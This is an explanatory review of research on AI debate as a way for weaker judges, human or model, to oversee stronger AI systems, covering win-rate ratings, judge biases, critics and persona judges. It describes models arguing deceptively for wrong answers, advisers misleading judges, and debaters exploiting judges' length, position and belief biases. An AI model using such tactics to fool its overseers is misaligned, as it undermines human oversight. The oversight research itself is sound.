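If weak debaters limit accuracy, stronger ones should raise it, provided that skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest side. To measure skill, Khan and colleagues started with the win rate, which is the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer, averaged over both ways of assigning the answers to the debaters. A debater whose average is above half is the more persuasive one.

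To compare many debaters, they converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning. The researchers chose the ratings that best fitted all the observed win rates, with plain Claude 2.1 set at zero. Across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had a rating of 141, so it should beat plain Claude 2.1 about 69 percent of the time.

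Calculating a debater's rating requires only the judge's verdicts, not the correct answers, so a developer could measure and improve persuasiveness on questions that nobody can answer. Using the rating also avoids a problem with tuning debaters for accuracy. Developers had trained these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A debater that always conceded when it was wrong would produce perfect accuracy in an experiment but would be useless when neither it nor anyone else knew which side was wrong. Conceding lowers a debater's rating, so choosing debaters by rating favors those that argue hard for both sides.

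But a rating cannot show whether persuasion helps judges reach the right answer. To find out, the researchers did use the answer key, giving each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. They treated the difference as the advantage of being right.

### Stronger debaters and stronger advisers

The team built 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. Some wrote a single argument, and others picked the best of up to 32. Some also revised their arguments after another model suggested improvements. The debaters met in 40 matches over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. They were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

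Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 different questions. The judge picked the right answer more often when the debater had a higher rating. Khan and colleagues found the same trend with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo. This makes it less likely that the trend was specific to GPT-4-Turbo, which had selected the winning arguments and was therefore judging arguments chosen to suit it.

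Advisers, by contrast, won more verdicts as the team picked from more candidate arguments, but judges became less accurate, because the selection helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. The researchers suggested that models trained to be honest already argue well for the truth, so they have more room to improve at deception. In a debate, the same selection also strengthens an opponent who can expose the deception.

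This contrast fits the claim by Irving and colleagues in 2018 that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues called it weak evidence that the best possible play would reveal the truth. Their optimization was also mild, since best-of-16 sampling only chooses among responses the model would already produce, while training can teach it new tactics. GPT-4-Turbo stopped becoming more persuasive at sixteen candidates.

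### How much of this applied to people

Every rating in the study came from model judges. The team did not run a tournament with human judges, so it could not calculate how persuasive each debater was to people. It ran a smaller experiment, with 32 new questions and 519 judgements, to see how well people did with two low-rated debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60).

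People were less accurate with either of these debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the trend. But they were about equally accurate with both, even though the two were 139 points apart and the Claude debater was only 62 points from GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues inferred that people would rank the debaters differently than models do, because different things persuade people and models.

Human judges evaluated only three debaters, on different sets of questions, and the strongest debater gave the best results. The study's title is based on the steady rise in accuracy across twenty debaters, which was measured with model judges. Kenton and colleagues later found a weaker effect using only model judges.

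Arguments selected to persuade one model can be less persuasive to another, even a closely related one. The GPT-4-Turbo judge's accuracy improved less with selection when GPT-4's base version, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, selected the arguments. A human judge presumably differs from GPT-4-Turbo more than the base version does.

The study's findings about human judges mostly concern how the procedures compare. The team varied the models, the instructions and the length of the arguments across the preparatory experiments and the main test. Human accuracy on debates read as finished transcripts stayed between 86 and 92 percent, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both.

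### Biases, evidence and confidence

Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse. Debaters' ratings rose when they wrote 200 or 300 words instead of 100. The team therefore imposed strict word limits so that debaters couldn't seem more skilled just by writing more.

Model judges also showed a position bias: swapping which answer was labelled A and which B could reverse their verdict on the same arguments. The effect was largest in GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap and was still more than 98 percent confident. People showed little of this bias when they read a debate, but more when they had to answer without one.

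With the first set of instructions, the model judge also evidently ignored the labels that marked quotations as verified or unverified. It was just as accurate when the researchers relabeled an honest debater's verified quotations as unverified. More explicit instructions fixed this. The 76 percent accuracy was measured after the team had spent months looking for faults in the model judge and correcting those it found.

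The team also tested how much the arguments contributed. A model judge that saw only the debaters' quotations was more accurate than one that saw both quotations and arguments, and a judge that saw only arguments did worst. Any free text gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. Parrish and colleagues found something similar with people, who benefited from quotations but gained nothing more from arguments. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the test with human judges, but 81 percent of the 16 they surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations. Much of the benefit of debate on this task may therefore come from having two opponents search a text for evidence and a program confirm that it is genuine.

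The model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and the weaker ones got noticeably worse after that. Letting a model judge question the debaters also lowered its accuracy. Asking questions made no difference for human judges, which surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions should be able to direct the debate towards whatever is unclear. Nobody tested people on longer debates, although 44 percent of those surveyed said more rounds would be useful.

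Human and model judges differed most clearly in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Human judges of debates were somewhat underconfident. When the team discarded verdicts given with less than 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and people were right on 94 percent of those. GPT-4-Turbo, judging the same transcripts, was consistently overconfident, so human confidence was the better guide to which verdicts were reliable.

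The human result differs from that of Michael and colleagues, whose judges were overconfident. Training may explain part of the difference, because Khan and colleagues gave their judges a calibration exercise of one to two hours. The scale may explain some of it too, since judges could not report more than 95 percent confidence on it.

Pooling verdicts made both human and model judges more accurate in debate. A vote weighted by confidence raised human accuracy from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Irving and Askell had asked whether teams judge better than individuals, and these teams did. But each person had read a separately generated debate on the question, so the vote may have corrected for debates that happened to be misleading as much as for individual misjudgements. Taking the majority of several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by 4 points in debate but slightly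 lowered it in consultancy, where the model tended to accept the adviser's answer each time.

### GPT-4 as judge of debates between people

The main experiments used AI debaters. One forum reader wondered about the reverse arrangement, with human debaters and GPT-4 as judge, because it might resemble a future in which debaters and judge have different strengths and the debaters know the judge's weaknesses. Valentine replied that the team had tried something similar by giving a GPT-4 judge the transcripts that Michael and colleagues had collected from human debaters. The judge was more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and it also agreed with the human judges much more often in debate. The team left this result out of the paper, and Valentine gave no figures.

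Some of the higher agreement between people and models in debates would appear even if they reasoned in unrelated ways, because judges who are usually right usually agree. The higher agreement is therefore limited evidence that model judges can stand in for people. If a person and a model had the accuracies in the table above and made independent errors, they would agree on about 70 percent of debates and 52 percent of consultancies. Agreement on the cases that people got wrong would be more informative, since it would show whether the same arguments mislead both.

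Valentine's more serious caveat was that the people in those transcripts were trying to convince another person. Debaters who knew that their judge was a language model would probably try strange strategies aimed at its weaknesses, and he would not be surprised if these worked well enough to break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He did not think this would count heavily against debate itself, because models of the time were far more vulnerable to such attacks than people were. By the same reasoning, an experiment in which such an attack fooled a model judge would be weak evidence about human judges.

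Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from the human transcripts. Its accuracy improved when it learned to output only the correct answer and fell when it also learned to reproduce the human judges' written reasoning. The second version is the closest the study came to the 2018 idea of a model that imitates human judgement, but the team scored it against the true answers and did not report how well it predicted people's decisions.

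### Objections to the title

Commenters in the same forum discussion also questioned how far the results extend. One objected that "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" sounds like a general law, and that people working on AI policy might read only the title. Changing "Leads" to "Led" would have fixed this. Another thought the title acceptable because titles are short, but criticized the abstract for saying that debate "consistently helps" without mentioning that the finding came from a single dataset, where the debaters could read a text that the judges could not.

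The team's early experiments support the narrower reading. Before turning to QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten standard tests, with no text hidden from the judge. On nine of the ten tests, debate did worse than simpler ways of using a single model. On graduate-level science questions, the debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case. The team also gave Claude 2 arguments from GPT-4, a stronger model, on a general knowledge test, and Claude 2 was no more accurate than it was alone. These experiments had no human judges, so they don't show whether people would have gained anything from the same debates.

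Valentine accepted that QuALITY is a narrow test and that the link between persuasiveness and accuracy had been shown only there. He did not consider the failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on the work and had not trained any models. He would count it against the method if debaters much stronger than GPT-4 could not help a GPT-4 judge on questions where they clearly outperformed it. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming's later replication on short stories, used little computing power and did not optimize the debaters for persuasiveness, so it does not test the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

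Valentine also promised to qualify the abstract. In their July 2024 revision, Khan and colleagues introduced the main result with the words "On the QuALITY comprehension task". The abstract in the conference proceedings from the same month lacks that phrase. Both versions keep the original title.

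## Two studies with model judges only

The next large experiment after the one by Khan and colleagues used no human judges. In July 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their model judges as stand-ins for people, chosen to cut costs and run experiments faster. They defined debate as a contest to convince "a human judge" in the abstract they posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, but wrote only "a judge" in the conference paper.

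### Nine tasks and four judges

Using models as judges allowed Kenton and colleagues to run a much broader test than Khan and colleagues had been able to run with people. Their test covered nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, and took about five million model calls.

Three were hidden-text tasks. One was QuALITY, and another was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third came from GPQA, a collection of very hard science questions, and let the debaters read an expert's explanation of the right answer. Five tasks hid nothing from the judge:

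- GPQA again, without the explanations
- MMLU, a broad test of school and college subjects
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems, with two short computer programs as the possible answers
- PrOntoQA, artificial logic puzzles

The ninth, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, played the debaters and the adviser. Each debate had three rounds, and for every turn the model wrote four statements and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small model that anyone can download. All four are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, though the differences between tasks and between judges are more likely to still hold.

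### Gains where a text was hidden, and few elsewhere

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is easy to beat, and a comparison with judges who answer unaided is a harder test of debate.

On the hidden-text tasks, debate beat the unaided baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B, which gained nothing. All four judges did better when they could read the text than they did with debate. This was disappointing because, in theory, a debate between good players should make the judge almost as accurate as reading the whole text would. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), a summary of the team's work, listed the shortfall among the results that challenged expectations.

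When judges had the same information as the debaters, the results depended on the judge. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate after a debate than on their own. GPT-3.5 was more accurate (p = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. They concluded that debate gave a small benefit or none. GPT-3.5's gain would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing two judges. On the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, its accuracy after a debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy on its own.

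Gemma 7B's failure fits Irving and Askell's idea that debate works only for judges above some level of ability. The failure doesn't show whether people are above that level, because Gemma 7B is weak in ways that people are not, and nobody gave people the same debates.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether stronger debaters make judges more accurate, as Khan and colleagues had found. They had five debaters argue in 512 single-round matches, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge. On hidden-text tasks, the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings. On the other text tasks, the debaters differed less in both their ratings and their effect on accuracy. Every debater did better when defending the right answer. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew with skill, but Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of that.

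The ratings have a further problem as evidence about people. GPT-3.5 scored lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that the Gemini judges preferred arguments written by Gemini models. If so, the Gemini models' apparent persuasiveness came partly from a preference that human judges would not share.

Most changes to the set-up made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and choosing the best of four statements did not help them. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either lowered accuracy or had no significant effect. Kenton and colleagues guessed that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. The judges also tended to favor an answer because of its position, more so in debates than in the other procedures. Khan and colleagues had seen the opposite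 in people.

### When the adviser chooses its own answer

A developer training a real system would probably let it give its own best answer, and the judge might then approve the system's mistakes along with its correct answers. To study this risk, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which the adviser defends an answer it chose itself, with open debate, in which one of the debaters does so.

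Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 88 percent of the hidden-text questions, 84 percent of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71 percent of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether Gemini's choice was right or wrong. In open debate, they followed its choice less often, and did a little worse when it was right but were much better at noticing when it was wrong.

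Overall accuracy can hide this improvement. Suppose the adviser is right on a share q of the questions, the judge agrees with a right answer with probability a, and the judge rejects a wrong answer with probability d. Then the judge's accuracy is

qa + (1 − q)d.

Each percentage point lost on a cancels more than five points gained on d when q is 0.84, and more than seven when q is 0.88. This helps explain why open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on the hidden-text tasks, even though open debate exposed far more errors. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both procedures, while weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

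Training depends instead on how much more often the judge rewards right answers than wrong ones. The judge rewards right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability 1 − d, so being right raises the expected reward by a + d − 1. If the judge is equally likely to reward either, this difference is zero, and the reward does not favor correcting mistakes. Kenton and colleagues warned that training through consultancy with a weak judge could amplify the adviser's errors. Open debate looked less likely to do so.

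The test was indirect, though. The team reused its existing debates and consultancies, keeping those in which the assigned answer happened to match the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly, rather than running new sessions in which a model chose freely. It also did not train any debaters or advisers. Model judges may be poor stand-ins for people in how much they defer, since people had been far more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo in ordinary consultancy on QuALITY. The warning may therefore overstate the danger with human judges, but no one has measured how people behave in these open versions of the tasks.

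### Weak judges or a weak method?

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, had judged incorrectly. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, where the judge receives a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat" and must decide whether a conclusion follows. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The 12 errors on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. Two others occurred because the honest side argued poorly, and two because the dishonest side got the judge to focus on only part of the question.

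The PrOntoQA errors differ from those Khan and colleagues found with human judges, which usually happened because the honest debater had picked poor quotations. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but in the logic puzzles a better judge could have used what the debaters supplied.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that language models may be much less used to weighing two opposing arguments than to answering questions directly, because developers train them largely to answer questions and choose training methods by how well the resulting models do on question-and-answer tests. If that is right, the disappointing results come partly from the judges' training and are weaker evidence about debate as a method. People have more practice hearing two sides of a dispute, so they might do better, but this is untested, and the study has no human verdicts to test it with. Kenton and colleagues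 listed the absence of people as a limitation, and called it a key uncertainty whether people could follow and accurately judge arguments from AI systems far more capable than themselves.

They suggested training judges specifically on debates and comparing them with people. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described a more definite plan. They thought the debaters' arguments "seem quite good" but the models were "not very good at judging debates", so their team was training its model judges to be "better proxies of human judges" and would train debaters afterwards. This would have brought model judges closer to the 2018 proposal for models that predict human verdicts.

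Two years later the team had not published such a judge. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported that most of the effort on overseeing stronger systems was going into debate experiments, which were still unpublished. The following month, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters but used an existing weaker model as the judge. They presented this setup as an older model supervising its successor.

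The team did study people in a task other than debate, in which human raters used an AI assistant to check facts in AI outputs. Shah and Farquhar said that evidence gathered by the AI helped the raters a lot, but that also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. Parrish and colleagues found something similar with quotations and arguments.

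### A critic for code and puzzles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the model is the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a person. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal asked whether debate makes the rewards more accurate when a weaker model grades a stronger one.

Their procedure was looser than the usual form of debate. The same model plays two roles, proposer and critic. The proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution, and the critic says whether the solution is right. The critic may agree with the proposer, so the model never has to defend an answer it would reject. Both write further statements, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this procedure with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In both procedures the judge sees the whole problem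 and the whole solution.

One task used 976 competitive programming problems from the CodeContests+ collection, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests hidden from the models. The other used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the answer must match a hidden grid exactly.

The researchers had learned to be careful about answer keys from earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems. In those experiments, debate had seemed to make judges accept 90 percent of wrong solutions, compared with 30 percent when they saw the solution alone. The researchers traced this to faulty instructions and tests, which could make a judge's correct decisions count as errors. One problem asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs correctly returned ten dates. The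 judge accepted them, but they failed the test because it was written for nine. An automated review found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 problems.

Elasky and colleagues did not score judges by simple accuracy. If a proposer is right on 74 percent of problems, a judge who approves everything is 74 percent accurate and useless. They used macro-F1, which is calculated separately for correct and incorrect solutions and then averaged. For each group,

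F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of solutions the judge rightly puts in the group, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. The judge who approves everything gets an F1 of about 0.85 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.42.

The table shows the five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and open consultancy, in percentage points.

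| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

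The three large gains are statistically significant, but the other two differences are not (p = 0.23 and p = 0.93). The experiment could reliably have detected gains of about three to five points in those two pairings, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

In the three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. The critic might show that a proposed rule failed on one of the grids, or give an input that would break the program. When the researchers replaced the critic with a second proposer that defended its own solution, one of the two Qwen judges did not improve significantly and the other got worse.

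### When the critic helped

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and this was true for all five debaters. They solved between 60 and 74 percent of the problems and, as critics, classified between 76 and 91 percent of solutions correctly. Because all five had this advantage, it cannot explain why debate helped three judges and not the others.

Elasky and colleagues found that comparing the critic with the judge better predicted whether debate would help. Debate helped when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was after seeing only the solution. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge or was slightly worse.

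The judge's behavior also mattered. The researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts from each pairing and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem for itself. In the successful pairings, judges did this in 78 to 100 percent of the verdicts, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67 to 82 percent without a critic and 16 to 31 percent with one. For Qwen3-4B, it was 61 to 67 percent without a critic and 25 to 53 percent with one. With a critic, these two judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion, while the others checked its claims.

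Elasky and colleagues therefore proposed that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. They called this a hypothesis supported by their own experiments, not a general law. They tested only five pairings, and both conditions held in the same three and failed in the other two, so the data can't separate the conditions' effects. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability could also explain the results.

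The successful judges' results also need to be read cautiously because, after hearing the critic, these judges scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. They used the critic's knowledge but added almost nothing measurable to it. A developer who could trust the critic could simply use its verdict. A separate judge is useful because the critic might mislead, but nobody had trained these critics to win. They mostly erred by missing mistakes and seldom invented them. Critics trained on the judge's verdicts might behave differently, because the training would reward them for winning.

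Later rounds did not measurably improve the judge's performance. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment, its macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from its score after a full debate, and in the successful pairings between 94 and 99 percent of its verdicts were the same. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from three rounds over one. Elasky and colleagues limited their conclusion to judging with finished models, since rebuttals might still be useful in training. The evidence from human judges is more mixed. An added reply did not help the judges in the study by Parrish and colleagues, but some judges in the study by Michael and colleagues made mistakes because they ended debates too soon.

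### A gain that depends on the judge

The size of the improvement also changed with the judge and its instructions. Elasky and colleagues rejudged the debates and consultancies from the larger Qwen pairing, using a judge as large as the debaters, simpler instructions, or both. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Judge and instructions | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain |
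|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The gain shrank because the judges got better at consultancy while debate scores hardly changed, and in the last row it is no longer statistically significant. The original instructions had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and work through an example of its own, which led the smaller judge to overrule correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the sounder estimate for the original pairing. But the simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because it more often gave its verdict in a form the software could not read.

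A few paragraphs of instructions can halve the gain for one model, so there is little basis for applying any of these figures to people. Nobody measured how well people would judge the same solutions without a critic, and the gain depends heavily on that starting point. Someone who cannot program could learn a great deal from a good critic but might be unable to check its claims about the code, while an experienced programmer could check them but might need the critic less. The two conditions do at least show that an experiment with human judges should measure how accurate they are before they see the critic's objections, and whether they test those objections or simply accept them.

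## Model judges given human beliefs

The model judges in these experiments had no declared opinions, but many people who might judge AI debates will already have a view on the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model judge more like such a person. They had people with opposing beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims about the disease, then told a language model to judge as each of those people. The human half of the study also tested belief bias, which debates about invented stories could not test.

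### Claims people had opinions about

Rahman and colleagues took their claims from CheckCOVID, a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to screen the claims against six of Irving and Askell's requirements for a good task, then chose 121 by hand. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking aerosols, and another was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. Judges had to decide whether each claim was true or false.

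To find judges, the team surveyed 650 US residents on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. It counted people as skeptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective, and as mainstream if they shared the scientific consensus. After checking the answers for clarity and consistency, it kept 34 people from each group and assigned them claims related to the survey questions.

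Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser before giving a new verdict. Judges could ask questions in each round. The debaters and advisers could cite web pages, including ones with misinformation, but the judges could not open them.

All 68 people did the consultancies first. For the debates, the team kept the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with more practice, which may have widened the difference between the two procedures. Each procedure produced 448 sessions.

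| Human judges | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, and the overall gain was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The abstract instead compares final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, giving differences of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics. The mainstream difference is significant (p < 0.01). For the skeptics, the text gives p = 0.2 but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The text is more believable, because with about 220 sessions per procedure, chance could easily produce a difference of under five points. A direct test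 found no significant difference between the groups in debate's advantage (p = 0.13).

Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges than for skeptics, mainly because consultancy misled the mainstream judges. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer in 39.5 percent of sessions, compared with 60.9 percent for skeptics. Across both groups, judges whose adviser argued for the wrong answer ended up with the right one in about 37 percent of sessions.

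Consultancy also made people's confidence less reliable. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. People's scores rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy and fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate.

The two groups were almost equally accurate before they heard any arguments. If their beliefs about the pandemic mattered, they mostly affected which claims people got wrong, not how many. Average accuracy does not measure that difference, either in people or in models that imitate them.

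### What the personas added

Each persona was a set of instructions to GPT-4o based on one participant. It gave the person's age, gender, politics, income, ethnicity, education, religion and a few other details, followed by yes-or-no answers to thirteen questions about COVID-19, such as whether masks offer real protection. It did not include the person's first verdict on the claim. In one version, the debaters also saw the persona and were told to use it to their advantage, while in the other they knew nothing about the judge.

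| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| Human judges | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Both kinds of persona judge were significantly more accurate than people (p < 0.01), while the plain models were about as accurate as people. Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, by as much as 19 points for Qwen.

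The model judges gave a verdict only at the end, so these scores do not separate the effect of the debate from the effect of GPT-4o's existing knowledge of a heavily documented disease. In a separate analysis of plain models, Rahman and colleagues reported that debate "sometimes" improved Qwen's accuracy over its unaided baseline, which suggests that it often did not.

GPT-4o surprisingly became eight points more accurate when it took on the beliefs of real people, half of them skeptics. The gain may have come from differences in the judges' instructions instead. Persona judges were told to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source address, and to challenge claims that lacked one. The plain judge received vaguer advice to consider how well the debaters used their sources. Khan and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues also found that a model judge's results can change with its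 instructions. Isolating the effect of the beliefs would require giving both judges the same rules about evidence.

### Few shared mistakes

Rahman and colleagues used a model to judge every claim that a person had judged, under the same procedure, and counted how often the verdicts matched.

| Procedure | Agreement with people, plain judge | Agreement with people, persona judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
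| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

In consultancy, the personas brought the model noticeably closer to human judges, though the stricter rules about evidence could also explain this. In debate, the personas made no clear difference. Agreement with skeptics was lower with the persona (64.8 percent) than without it (70.4 percent), but with 216 sessions the difference may be due to chance.

The team compared these figures with 50 percent, the rate expected from coin flips. That standard is too low for judges who are usually right. If a person is right with probability h and a model with probability m, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

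hm + (1 − h)(1 − m).

Unrelated errors would produce a figure of about 61 percent for people and persona judges after a debate, 5 points below the observed 66.1 percent. For people and the plain judge, they would produce 58 percent, 10 points below the observed figure.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many mistakes people and models shared, assuming that the accuracy and agreement figures describe the same sessions. If a is the rate of agreement, both judges are wrong in a share

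(a + 1 − h − m) / 2

of sessions. That is about 9 percent for people and persona judges and 14 percent for people and the plain judge. People were wrong in 30 percent of sessions. So when a person made a mistake, the persona judge built to imitate them repeated it only about 30 percent of the time, while a judge with no persona repeated it about 47 percent of the time. By this estimate, the personas made GPT-4o a worse guide to where people go wrong.

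A person and the persona modeled on them can make the same mistake for different reasons. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), which evaluates simulated populations, tests whether they make the same kinds of errors as real people, separately from whether their averages match. On puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, it checks whether simulated people choose that answer as often as real people do or make other errors. Rahman and colleagues recorded which persuasive strategies appeared in the debates, most often conflicting evidence, but not whether a person and their persona were persuaded by the same arguments.

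### Better supervisors and worse stand-ins

Rahman and colleagues concluded that persona judges provide "more reliable oversight than corresponding human judges." In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a more accurate judge is better whether or not it resembles any person, so the persona can be treated as a set of instructions that happened to work. The evidence that persona judges can supervise models is still limited, because the debated claims had known answers, the debaters had not been trained to win, and the judge was the same model as the debaters.

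Persona judges' extra accuracy can make them better supervisors, but it is an error when they stand in for human judges. A developer who used them to predict how well people would supervise these debates would have overestimated human accuracy by seven or eight points.

The mismatch matters most in conditions that no person has judged. Persona judges were about as accurate when the debaters knew their beliefs as when they did not. This doesn't show that tailoring arguments to a human judge is harmless, because no human judge faced debaters who knew their beliefs. Rahman and colleagues left that test to future work. People may be easier to mislead when a debater knows what they want to hear. The study was also extended to 184 claims about climate change, again using only model judges.

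*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), another debate study with a model judge, is more cautious, acknowledging that such a judge probably cannot fully replicate human judgement on subjective questions, where the judge's prior beliefs matter most. In a later experiment, Carro and colleagues also induced beliefs in model judges and found that debate mostly did not help them.

### Whether personas reproduce people

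Outside debate research, social scientists have tested personas against the people they describe. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, these "digital twins" averaged 0.748. Personas with only demographic details scored 0.746, a model with no persona 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The correlation between people and their twins, which measures how well the model distinguishes between people, averaged only 0.20.

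The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people did not, which was part of a pattern that Peng and colleagues called hyper-rationality. A description of someone's beliefs can leave a model's own knowledge intact, which may help explain why the COVID-19 personas were more accurate than the people they were based on.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to judging a debate. In it, 391 people in the UK gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their views again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then did the same, each using personas based on the participants' demographics and personalities.

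When the models knew a person's starting view, five of the six showed no significant overall bias in predicting their final view, though individual predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting view, all six failed. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. The COVID-19 personas included answers to related questions but not the person's starting verdict on the claim, which is the closest equivalent to the starting view that mattered here.

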